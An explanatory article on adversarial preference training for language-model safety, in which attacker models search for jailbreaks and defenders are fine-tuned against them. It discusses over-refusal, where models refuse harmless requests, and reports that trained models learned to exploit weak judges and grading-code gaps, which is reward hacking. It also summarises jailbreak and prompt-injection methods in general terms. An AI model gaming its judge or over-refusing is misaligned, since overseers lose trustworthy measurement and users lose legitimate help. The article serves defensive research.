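# Training language models against an attacker: game formulations of preference optimisation for safety

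## Preference training, jailbreaks and the idea of training against an attacker

In adversarial training for safety, an attacker keeps searching for inputs that make a language model misbehave, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the inputs it finds. The model being trained is called the defender, and it is the one the developer would eventually deploy. The attacker is usually another language model that writes prompts. A judge, which is a classifier or a further language model, scores the defender's answers or picks the better of two, and both the attacker and the defender learn from its verdicts. Researchers often describe this as a game because what helps one side mostly hurts the other. The method combines older work on preference training, a standard way of teaching a chat model which answers people want, with older work on making image classifiers robust to doctored pictures.

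### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A language model assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Preference training shifts those probabilities towards answers that people like. It learns from preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Pairs are popular because most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one.

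The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, turns such comparisons into numbers. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a labeller preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 2 gives 88%.

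The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a reward model to the pairs and then trains the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the starting point. The KL divergence measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from the reference, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises that movement. The penalty keeps the model in the region where the reward model is accurate and discourages collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

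Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, got rid of the separate reward model. The objective above has a known best solution, in which each answer's reference probability is multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and the results rescaled to sum to one. Solving that for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

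The awkward rescaling term $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry only ever uses the gap between two answers to the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is the DPO loss, averaged over all pairs of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

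In a made-up example, the prompt is a harmful request, the preferred answer refuses, the rejected answer complies, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Under the reference model, the refusal has a log-probability of −20 and the compliant answer −18, so the compliant answer is about seven times as likely. Training starts from the reference model, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. After some training steps, the refusal's log-probability is −15 and the compliant answer's is −33. The refusal has gained 5 and the compliant answer has lost 15, so the margin inside the brackets is $0.1 \times (5 + 15) = 2$ and the loss is 0.127.

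The strength of the next update scales with $\sigma$ of the negative margin. This weight was 0.5 at the start and is now 0.12, so the pair has about a quarter of its initial effect now that the model orders it correctly. A pair with a margin of −2 would have a weight of 0.88. At $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 2 requires a total shift of 20 in log-probability, compared with 2 at $\beta = 1$. A low $\beta$ therefore lets the model move far from its reference.

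Every term in this loss belongs to some prompt in the dataset. How the model behaves on any other prompt is left to generalisation.

### Jailbreaks, attack success rate and over-refusal

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help its safety training forbids. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes it as a harmful request wrapped in framing such as role-play or a hypothetical scenario. The rewording keeps the intent, but the model no longer refuses. Prompt injection is a related attack in which hostile instructions override a higher-priority instruction. The hostile instructions are often in a web page or document that an AI agent reads while working for someone else.

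The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that a judge marks as having produced the unwanted behaviour. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats ASR as an estimate rather than a property of the model. The estimate depends on which harmful requests the tester starts from, what the attacker may do to them, how the tester combines repeated tries, and who judges the results. For example, if each attempt on a request independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is about 40%. Published papers report both kinds of figure as ASR.

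The judge's accuracy also matters. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six automated judging methods on the same human-labelled answers. One of the two test sets held 330 answers, none of them outright refusals, and human labellers marked 73 as successful jailbreaks, an attack success rate (ASR) of 22%. Mu's precision and F1 figures imply that the method from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, wrongly flagged 30 of the 85 answers it flagged and missed 18 real successes. Its ASR of 26% is close to the human figure only because these errors partly cancel. They don't cancel in training, where each false positive rewards the attacker for a failed attack.

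A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so ASR means little without a measure of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests because they look harmful. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, give the example of someone asking how to kill a Linux process, which is routine computer maintenance. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, tested an existing defence called LLM-LAT on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Harmful answers almost disappeared, but compliance with the harmless prompts in XSTest, a standard over-refusal test, fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. Scores on such tests do not carry over directly to ordinary use because, as *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) points out, the prompts are deliberately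 unlike typical user queries.

### Why a fixed list of attacks is not enough

The obvious fix is to collect known jailbreaks, pair each with a refusal, and train on those pairs. This helps, but only partly. Liu and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as a defender against a fixed set of attack prompts, and it soon appeared almost perfect on them. On a separate evaluation, the adversarial prompts of WildJailbreak, training reduced the attack success rate (ASR) only from 74.2% to 51.4%. When the same model was trained against an attacker that changed along with it, the ASR was 27.2%.

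Paulus and colleagues saw a related gap when they tested an untrained defender, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Precomputed jailbreaks found on other models succeeded 31.6% of the time, while established attack methods run directly against the model succeeded 45.0% to 61.6% of the time. The comparison is loose because those methods get many tries per request, but a real attacker also gets many tries.

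Part of the problem is that a list of attacks reflects the model on which they were found. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave the same safety training to 1-billion-parameter models from 75 pretraining runs, covering 25 data recipes with three random seeds each. The most effective of 91 attack templates was the same in only 27% of pairs of models that differed in pretraining seed, compared with 67% of pairs that differed only in the order of the later training examples. A list from another model is therefore a poor guide to which attack will work best. It will still find many weaknesses, because the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model broke models from other runs of the same data only about 7% less often.

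Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Attacker Moves Second* that training on a fixed set of attacks does not generalise, and that only attacks optimised inside the training loop have given meaningful robustness. They base this largely on experience with image classifiers.

### Putting the attacker inside the loop

The image-classifier work has a standard formulation, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out as a min-max problem:

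$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation represents the attack. For each image $x$ with correct label $y$, it looks for the change $\delta$ that raises the classifier's loss $L$ the most, within a set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed changes (for instance, no pixel may change by more than a small amount). The outer minimisation then repairs the classifier by adjusting its parameters $\theta$ so that even the worst allowed change does little harm. If the worst-case loss is small for every image, no allowed attack works, but the formula gives no guarantee against attacks outside $\mathcal{S}$.

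The guarantee also depends on the inner search finding the worst case. Mądry and colleagues had decent evidence that it does. They restarted a gradient-based search from 100,000 random points around individual images, and the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. Their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on small colour photographs under the strongest attacks they tried.

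Neither assumption holds for text. There is no natural limit on how much an attacker may change a prompt, except that the request should stay the same, and somebody has to judge whether it does. Text is also discrete, so an attacker who changes a sentence by following a gradient can't be sure the result will be another sentence. Using a language model as the attacker avoids this second problem because its output is already text.

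*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) started this line of work. One language model wrote questions, a 280-billion-parameter chatbot answered them, and a classifier flagged offensive answers. Half a million questions from an attacker with no special training drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time. Perez and colleagues then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, with the classifier's score as its reward and a KL penalty to hold it near its starting point. With the weakest penalty they tried, the rate passed 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", all variations on what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. This is attacker collapse, in which the attacker keeps repeating one attack that works. A defender trained on such output would learn mainly to handle questions about invisibility. A stronger penalty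 kept the questions about as varied and as difficult as those written by paid human adversaries, but lowered the success rate.

The chatbot itself never changed in those experiments, so they solved only the inner half of the min-max problem. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment*, write both halves into the preference objective:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\min_{x' \in \mathcal{A}(x)} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x')}\big[r(x',y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x')\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x')\big)\Big]$$

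The signs have flipped because $r$ is a reward where $L$ was a loss. The set $\mathcal{A}(x)$ holds the attacker's rewrites of $x$, which serves as the seed prompt, meaning the plain request that the attacker starts from. In practice the attacker samples eight rewrites and training uses the most damaging of them, a far weaker search than the one available for images. It still made a difference on Mistral-7B, a small open model:

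| Training | ASR, plain harmful requests | ASR, searched suffixes | Refusals on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.25% | 67.50% | 20.00% |
| DPO on fixed pairs | 32.50% | 58.75% | 29.33% |
| Adversarial Preference Learning | 11.25% | 41.25% | 40.89% |

The suffixes in the third column are strings of tokens that an optimiser searches for and appends to the request. DPO on fixed pairs nearly halved the success rate of plain requests but reduced that of suffix attacks much less. Training against the attacker lowered both rates more than DPO did, though four in ten suffix attacks still succeeded.

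The last column appears to show the downside, a rise in over-refusal. Wang and colleagues describe it as the rate of false refusals on 250 harmless prompts, but neither 29.33% nor 40.89% corresponds to a whole number of prompts out of 250. Both correspond to whole numbers out of 450, the size of the full XSTest set, which includes 200 prompts that a model should refuse. If the refusals were counted over the full set, some of the rise is correct behaviour, and over-refusal increased less than the column suggests.

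### Games with similar names

The method names in this literature are easy to confuse. In Adversarial Preference Learning, the opponent writes prompts. In *Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023), there is no attacker; the opponent is the reward model, which learns to distinguish the language model's answers from good human-annotated ones. *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* (2024) describes Game-theoretical Preference Optimization, in which the opponent writes prompts and earns a bonus for varying them. Separate work on general alignment uses a preference model to compare answers and seeks a policy that wins at least half the time against any other, which Rafailov and colleagues, citing earlier research, call a von Neumann winner.

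### The decisions in order

Training a defender against a prompt-writing attacker starts with choosing the rewards, because they determine what counts as winning. A defender rewarded only for avoiding harm can win by refusing everything. Liu and colleagues therefore draw half their seed prompts from harmless requests and reward the attacker for provoking either a harmful answer or a wrongful refusal. The rewards also have to keep the attacker's rewrites faithful to the intent of the seed prompt, or the attacker will score easily by changing the subject.

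The developer chooses whether one model plays both attacker and defender or the attacker is a separate model with its own weights. The attack can also be a disturbance to the defender's internal activations instead of text, as in refusal-feature adversarial training. The developer also chooses whether the attacker and defender take long turns, with one frozen while the other learns, or both update at every step.

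The checks are best chosen before training begins, so that some attacks can be held out. If the training attacker's success rate falls, the defender may have become robust, or the attacker may have come to rely on one kind of attack that the defender has learned to recognise. A new search for attacks against the trained defender helps distinguish these cases, and testing the defender on harmless requests shows how much of the gain came from refusing more.

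## Deciding what each side is rewarded for and who judges

Both players learn whatever behaviour raises their reward, including behaviour the developer did not intend to reward. Published designs reward the defender for safe answers and the attacker for unsafe ones. They differ in how they treat answers that are harmless but unhelpful, and in how a judge turns an answer into a reward.

### Two payoff designs

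Liu and colleagues' method, Self-RedTeam, is built on a zero-sum game, in which the attacker's reward is always the negative of the defender's. WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter safety classifier, gives each exchange three yes-or-no labels: whether the attacker's prompt is harmful, whether the defender's answer is harmful, and whether that answer is a refusal. The defender gains a fixed amount for a harmless answer and loses the same amount for a harmful one. It also gains a second amount for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses that amount for answering a harmful prompt or refusing a harmless one.

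In AdvGame, the method of Paulus and colleagues, a general-purpose language model judges which of two outputs wins. When the seed prompt is harmful, it picks the better deflection, meaning an answer that offers safe information close to the topic. When the seed is benign, it picks the more compliant answer. The criteria are swapped for the attacker, whose winning prompt is the one that drew the more compliant answer on a harmful seed or the better deflection on a benign one.

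| | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful seed, defender gains from | a harmless answer that is also a refusal | the better deflection |
| Harmful seed, attacker gains from | a harmful answer that is not a refusal | the more compliant answer |
| Benign seed, defender gains from | a harmless answer that is not a refusal | the more compliant answer |
| Benign seed, attacker gains from | a refusal or a harmful answer | the better deflection |
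| Source of the harmful/benign label | WildGuard's reading of the rewritten prompt | the dataset's label for the seed |
| Effect of an unfaithful rewrite | the attacker loses a fixed amount | the attacker's prompt cannot win, and the defender learns nothing from it |
| Zero-sum? | yes, for harm and refusal | no |

These rewards encourage different responses to harmful prompts. If both of Self-RedTeam's reward amounts are 1, the defender receives 2 for refusing a harmful prompt, −2 for a harmful answer, and 0 for a safe answer that WildGuard does not count as a refusal. AdvGame instructs its judge to give a flat refusal 3 to 5 points out of 10 and a constructive redirection 8 to 10. A benchmark that counts refusals could therefore understate AdvGame's safety, and Paulus and colleagues had their evaluation judge look for harmful content instead.

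The source of the harmful/benign label matters most when an attack is well disguised. If WildGuard mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one and both amounts are 1, a defender that refuses gains 1 for a harmless answer and loses 1 for refusing a prompt labelled benign. A defender that complies loses 1 for a harmful answer and gains 1 for not refusing. Both total zero, so the reward no longer favours refusal. The attacker also gains nothing, and it is penalised for an unfaithful rewrite. Training therefore steers it away from the disguises that fool the classifier.

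AdvGame avoids this problem because each seed comes with a label, so its judge never has to decide whether a request is dangerous. When scoring deflection, the judge measures only how well an answer avoids the question, so an example in its instructions gives a straightforward chocolate cake recipe a score of 0.

Both games add terms to their core rewards. Self-RedTeam also rewards both players for keeping to an output format and the attacker for faithful rewrites, and neither reward is offset by a loss for the other player. Liu and colleagues treat these rewards as soft limits on the strategies a player may use, and apply their zero-sum analysis only to the rewards for harm and refusal. *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* instead includes the extra term in both players' payoffs. The defender's payoff is $r(x,y) - R_{\mathrm{div}}(x)$, where $r$ is a reward model's score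 for the answer and $R_{\mathrm{div}}$ is the attacker's bonus for varied prompts. The attacker receives the negative of the whole expression, so the game stays zero-sum. The bonus depends only on the prompt, so the defender cannot affect it and learns as if it were absent.

### Why AdvGame does not simply flip the sign

Paulus and colleagues decided against making AdvGame zero-sum because the attacker's job would be too easy. The attacker would win whenever the defender's answer was bad by the defender's own standard, so it could succeed by getting the defender to produce gibberish, which is neither a good deflection nor a compliant answer. The researchers expect such a game to end far from a useful equilibrium, with a defender that is not robust.

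Some invented scores for three answers to a harmful seed show the difference:

| Answer | Deflection score | Compliance score | Attacker's reward if negated | Attacker's reward if swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful redirection | 9 | 0 | −9 | 0 |
| Full compliance | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, the attacker earns as much from gibberish as from full compliance. With swapped rewards, it earns a reward only for compliance, so gibberish is a bad result for both players and the game is no longer zero-sum.

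The objection is weaker against Self-RedTeam, which does not score deflection. If WildGuard labels gibberish as neither harmful nor a refusal, and both amounts are 1, the attacker's reward for it is 0, compared with −2 for a refusal and 2 for a harmful answer. The attacker therefore has some reason to provoke gibberish but a stronger reason to provoke harmful answers.

None of AdvGame's ablations changes only the payoff rule, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The closest comparison is between Self-RedTeam and a version of AdvGame trained with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores each output relative to others sampled for the same input. On Qwen2.5-7B, the AdvGame version had a lower attack success rate (ASR) on both HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests with precomputed jailbreaks (14.9% vs. 16.8%), and WildJailbreak (22.3% vs. 41.1%). But besides its payoff rule,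 it also had a separate attacker and a different judge, and any of these differences could explain the gap.

### Benign seeds and faithful rewrites

Both games use benign seeds so that the defender doesn't benefit from refusing everything. Liu and colleagues also leave half of each kind of seed unchanged, so the defender sees four equal groups: plain harmful requests, disguised harmful requests, plain harmless requests, and harmless requests that the attacker has rewritten to look dangerous. The last group discourages the defender from refusing requests based on appearance alone.

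This protection extends only to the kinds of prompts the attacker writes. After AdvGame training, Llama 3.1's compliance with WildJailbreak's harmless but suspicious-looking prompts fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, while Qwen2.5's fell from 100% to 94.4%. Paulus and colleagues attribute the Llama result to its weaker attacker, which they think rarely wrote the harder kind of benign prompt. They suggest adding more such prompts to the training data.

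Training against prompt injection is another way to penalise blanket refusal. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained mainly to hijack AI agents while they work. The defender always has a legitimate task, such as summarising a document, and its reward depends on ignoring the injected instructions and finishing the task, so it fails if it does nothing.

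Seeds only help if the attacker's rewrites are faithful to them, so both Self-RedTeam and AdvGame check for this. Without the check in AdvGame, an attacker could turn a benign seed into a harmful request, and the judge would still reward the defender for complying because the seed is labelled benign. AdvGame therefore discards the defender's answers to unfaithful prompts. If only one of the attacker's two prompts is faithful, that prompt wins automatically. If neither is faithful, the attacker learns nothing from that seed.

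In Self-RedTeam, the check protects the mix of training prompts. Without it, the attacker could turn most benign seeds harmful, leaving the defender with little practice at answering harmless requests. The defender still gets its reward for refusing a benign seed that the attacker has turned harmful, because WildGuard labels the rewritten prompt afresh.

Self-RedTeam's test is also looser. It checks only that the rewrite has the same label as the seed, so a harmful request about one subject can become a harmful request about another and still pass. The attacker is instructed to stay on topic, but its reward does not depend on whether it does. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker alone against a fixed defender, it drifted towards requests about disinformation campaigns whatever the seed, a change that a label test cannot detect.

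AdvGame's instructions to its attacker define a faithful rewrite differently for harmful and benign seeds. For a harmful seed, any answer to the rewrite must also answer the original, so the attacker can't water the request down. For a benign seed, any answer to the original must also answer the rewrite, so the attacker can't add a demand that wasn't in the original.

GPT-Red's rules are even stricter about what counts as an attack. A mixture of code and language-model checks gives an invalid attack a reward of 0, for example when the attacker has changed something that a real outsider could not reach. In the jailbreak environments, the attacker's reward rises as the defender's answer approaches the most harmful answer possible. To close two loopholes, Wallace and colleagues reject prompts that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for a superficial change such as translation,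 because the user would learn nothing new from the answer. They also reject prompts that don't resemble a plausible conversation.

### Judging one answer at a time or two together

A pointwise judge scores one answer at a time, while a pairwise judge picks the better of two answers to the same request. Paulus and colleagues prefer pairwise judging because language models are more reliable at comparing than at scoring. The meaning of a score like 7 out of 10 can shift from one call to the next, so a judge that sees two answers separately may give the better one 7 and the worse one 8.

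In the judge instructions that Paulus and colleagues publish, the pairwise judge gives each answer a score from 0 to 10. But it reads both answers before scoring either, so it scores each one in comparison with the other.

Paulus and colleagues compared the two kinds of judge by training Qwen2.5-7B with each. In the pointwise run, the judge scored each answer in a separate call, and the answer with the higher score became the preferred one in the pair. Both runs therefore trained on preference pairs, but they differed in whether the judge saw the answers together.

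| Judge during training | ASR, HarmBench | ASR, WildJailbreak | ASR, role-play jailbreaks | Arena-Hard (general helpfulness, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 61.3 |
| Pointwise | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% | 56.3 |

The pointwise judge produced a less safe and less helpful defender than the pairwise judge, even though validation rewards during training were higher for both attacker and defender. Choosing between the two runs by reward would therefore have meant picking the worse defender. The rewards were not on the same scale because each run used its own judge, and Paulus and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to exploit the pointwise one. They saw a similar pattern when they replaced the 32-billion-parameter judge with a 7-billion-parameter one and rewards rose, possibly because the smaller judge was easier to fool.

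In AdvGame's comparison of training methods, most of DPO's apparent advantage over GRPO on HarmBench disappears when both use a pointwise judge. DPO scored 4.7% with a pairwise judge and 14.1% with a pointwise judge, while GRPO scored 14.9% with a pointwise judge (lower is better).

These results come from one small model, and Paulus and colleagues do not claim that pairwise judging is always better. When they used a pairwise judge with GRPO, converting its verdicts into scores, safety improved but general usefulness fell noticeably. They kept the pointwise judge for their main GRPO results.

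### When the judge makes mistakes

Replacing the language-model judge with code does not remove the problem. In one GPT-Red environment, the system prompt banned symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in a different script, and the grading code counted the reply as a violation. This attack succeeded by exploiting a gap between the written rule and its enforcement, so it revealed little about security. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers commonly exploited such ambiguous cases.

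Liu and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence that Self-RedTeam's gains don't come only from exploiting WildGuard's quirks. In the most direct test, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with a different classifier, Qwen3Guard, and graded the result with WildGuard. The model's ASR on WildJailbreak was 86.4% before training, 48.9% after training with WildGuard, and 44.1% after training with Qwen3Guard. The Qwen3Guard-trained model did better than the WildGuard-trained one on 8 of 11 measures. If the gains came from quirks of WildGuard, the WildGuard-trained model should have had the advantage. The comparison cannot rule out blind spots that both classifiers share.

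Liu and colleagues also ran fresh attacks and had other models judge the results. With a HarmBench classifier as judge, the 7-billion-parameter model's ASR fell from 30.5% to 18.5% against PAIR, which uses a language model to refine its prompt repeatedly, and from 55.5% to 33.6% against AutoDAN, which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm. Against X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack judged by GPT-4o, ASR fell only from 88% to 80%, a difference of four of the 50 harmful behaviours tested.

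The remaining evidence is weaker than it sounds. Liu and colleagues say that four benchmarks with predefined labels, including XSTest and StrongREJECT, do not depend on a guard model. But the labels only show whether each prompt is harmful, and the paper's appendix describes using a harmfulness or refusal classifier to judge the model's answers. Liu and colleagues also say that Self-RedTeam improved on all four benchmarks, but Llama 3.1's rate of safe responses on StrongREJECT fell from 97.1% to 95.8%.

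As the defender improves and fewer attacks succeed, even an honest and fairly accurate judge gives a larger share of its rewards by mistake. Suppose that 1% of attacks succeed, and that the judge detects 95% of successes but wrongly counts 2% of failures as successes. Out of 10,000 attacks, it rewards 95 of the 100 that succeed and 198 of the 9,900 that fail, so 68% of the attacker's 293 rewards are mistakes.

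The same judge looks very different at other stages of training:

| True success rate | Successes rewarded, per 10,000 attacks | Failures rewarded | Share of rewards that are mistakes | ASR the judge reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,900 | 160 | 8% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 475 | 190 | 29% | 6.7% |
| 1% | 95 | 198 | 68% | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 200 | 95% | 2.1% |

Mistakes outnumber real successes once the true rate drops below about 2.1%, and the reported attack success rate cannot fall below 2%. A developer watching the curve would see it flatten and might conclude that the two sides had reached a stalemate, even though the defender was still improving and the attacker was learning mostly from noise.

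The arithmetic is also optimistic about the judge, because it assumes that false alarms occur at random. An attacker in training repeats whatever earned a reward. If some style of prompt leads to safe answers that the judge tends to misclassify as unsafe, the attacker will produce more of that style and the false-alarm rate will climb above 2%. Each false alarm also penalises the defender for a safe answer, which may push it towards blunter refusals.

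A false-alarm rate of 2% may be optimistic. The errors in Mu's test imply that the JailbreakBench method wrongly flags about 12% of failed attacks as successful and detects about 75% of successful ones. If only 1% of attacks truly succeeded, 94% of rewards would be mistakes at those rates. Mu's test set was harder to judge than a typical set of answers because it contained no outright refusals, but an attacker has good reason to look for hard cases.

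A second judge helps if it makes different errors from the first. Suppose the attacker is rewarded only when both judges agree that an attack succeeded, and that the judges have the original error rates but make mistakes independently. At a true success rate of 1%, about 4 failures and 90 successes per 10,000 attacks would be rewarded. If the second judge repeats half of the first judge's false alarms, the number of rewarded failures rises to 99, so most rewarded attacks are again failures. Checking rewarded attacks by hand is laborious, but it matters most late in training, when there are few of them.

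AdvGame's judge compares attack prompts in pairs. If both prompts are faithful, it always picks the one whose answer came closer to complying, even when both attacks failed. The attacker can therefore keep learning when attacks rarely succeed, but it then learns from small differences between safe answers, where the judge is least likely to be reliable.

### Training the judge as well

In both Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, the judge stays fixed while the models it judges change. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* is motivated by a problem this causes in ordinary preference training. A reward model learns from human comparisons of one set of answers, and its scores become less reliable as the language model trains and its answers stop resembling that set. Collecting new human comparisons after every round would fix this but would be expensive.

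The method instead makes the reward model the language model's opponent. Writing $\pi$ for the language model, $r$ for the reward model, and "gold" for a collection of high-quality reference answers, the objective is

$$\min_{r}\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathrm{gold}}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

The language model is trained to raise the scores of its own answers, while the reward model is trained to widen the score gap between gold answers and the language model's. To keep the game sensible, the language model must stay close to its reference model, as in DPO, and the reward model's implied preferences must stay close to those of the human labellers.

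The two models take turns, each training for one pass through its data while the other stays frozen. When it is the reward model's turn, the language model answers a set of queries that already have gold answers. The reward model then minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_{\mathrm{gold}})-r(x,y_{\mathrm{sample}})\big)\big]-\beta_2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

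The first term trains the reward model to rank gold answers above fresh samples. The second, weighted by $\beta_2$, repeats the ordinary training on human preference pairs. On its turn, the language model samples four answers per query, the updated reward model scores them, and any standard preference method can then train the language model on the scored answers.

The experiments used two 7-billion-parameter models and a public dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Human-written gold answers were too expensive, so GPT-4 wrote them. The reward model's accuracy on held-out human comparisons shows which parts of the method matter:

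| Reward model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Human pairs only | 63.0% | 0.019 |
| Full method, round 1 | 66.7% | 0.033 |
| Full method, round 3 | 67.6% | 0.031 |
| Round 1 without the human-pair term | 56.6% | 0.167 |
| Round 3, continuing from the previous round's reward model | 64.2% | 0.093 |

Calibration error measures how far the reward model's stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies. The full method made the reward model more accurate but somewhat overconfident or underconfident. Without the human pairs, the reward model learned only to beat its opponent, and its accuracy fell most of the way to chance, which made it too poor to train with. Continuing to train the previous round's reward model, instead of retraining from the base model, worked well for the language model in round 2 but failed in round 3.

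The adversarial reward model also improved the language model. With DPO on the stronger of the two starting models, it raised the win rate against that starting model from 68.9% to 74.2%. Losses stayed at 14.9%, so the extra wins came from former ties. Some of the improvement may come from GPT-4's answers rather than the game, because the ordinary reward model never saw them. A fairer control would have given the ordinary reward model those answers once, without any alternation.

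The larger limitation for safety training is that the queries come from a fixed dataset, and neither model in this game writes hostile prompts. The reward model gets better at judging the language model's current answers to those queries, but neither model learns about harmful requests disguised as harmless ones.

*The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also trains a critic alongside the model it criticises, but the two cooperate. Its method, WaltzRL, has a conversation agent that answers the user and a feedback agent that suggests improvements when an answer is unsafe or needlessly unhelpful. The feedback agent's main reward, the Dynamic Improvement Reward, depends on how well the conversation agent uses its advice. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* instead rewards the critic for telling good answers from the model's own.

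The two agents still work together after training. The feedback agent gives feedback only when needed, and the conversation agent then revises the faulty answer instead of discarding it. Zhang and colleagues report that unsafe answers on WildJailbreak fell from 39.0% to 4.6%, and that over-refusals on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, fell from 45.3% to 9.9%. Both rates are for the two agents together, so they are not directly comparable with the attack success rate of a defender that answers alone.

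Zhang and colleagues also used a fixed list of prompts, training on 10,000 adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak and 10,000 borderline prompts from OR-Bench, split evenly between two stages. Both headline results were therefore measured on the same families of prompts as the training data, and an attacker that adapts to the pair might do considerably better.

DuoGuard, which Liu and colleagues cite as related work, comes closer to training a judge under attack. It trains a prompt generator and a safety classifier against each other with repeated rounds of DPO. But the classifier is the defender, and no chat model learns from its judgments.

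## Training in rounds: find attacks, then repair the model

The simplest schedule runs in rounds. The developer freezes the defender, searches for prompts that break it, fine-tunes it on those prompts, and then searches again against the repaired model. Each side trains against a frozen copy of the other.

### One round, step by step

Diao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SEAS*, use DPO for both sides. Their attacker and defender both start from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model, and a round goes as follows:

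1. The attacker reads three example attacks of one type and writes five new prompts of that type. It does this for 5,000 sets of examples.
2. The frozen defender answers each prompt five times, which gives 125,000 exchanges.
3. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, labels each answer safe or unsafe.
4. The developer turns the labels into preference pairs for both models.
5. Each model trains on its pairs with its own previous version as the reference model. The updated models then begin the next round.

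With placeholders for the content, the two kinds of pair look like this:

| | Pair for the defender | Pair for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Input | "Write a scene in which a character explains [forbidden thing]." | Three example prompts of the same type |
| Preferred output | "I can write the scene, but the character won't explain [forbidden thing]." | A new prompt that drew an unsafe answer |
| Rejected output | "Here is the scene. [The character explains the forbidden thing.]" | A new prompt that drew only safe answers |

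The defender generates both answers in its pair, so a prompt yields a pair only if the defender gives it at least one safe and one unsafe answer. If each answer is unsafe with probability $p$, the chance of getting both kinds in five tries is $1 - p^5 - (1-p)^5$. This is 94% when $p$ is 50%, 23% when it is 5%, and 5% when it is 1%. The formula is symmetrical, so a prompt that gets an unsafe answer 99% of the time also yields a pair only 5% of the time. The most effective attacks are therefore hard to learn from, unless the safe answer comes from somewhere else. SEAS needs only 2,000 pairs from 25,000 prompts, so a low yield is enough.

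### Early versions

*MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) ran four rounds of training without preference pairs. The attacker and defender were both 65-billion-parameter LLaMA models, and they started with about 2,400 hand-written hostile prompts, 1,700 of them for training. In each round, the attacker wrote new prompts similar to ones that had worked before, then trained to imitate the new ones that succeeded. The defender trained to imitate its own answers, but only those that two reward models scored as both safe and helpful.

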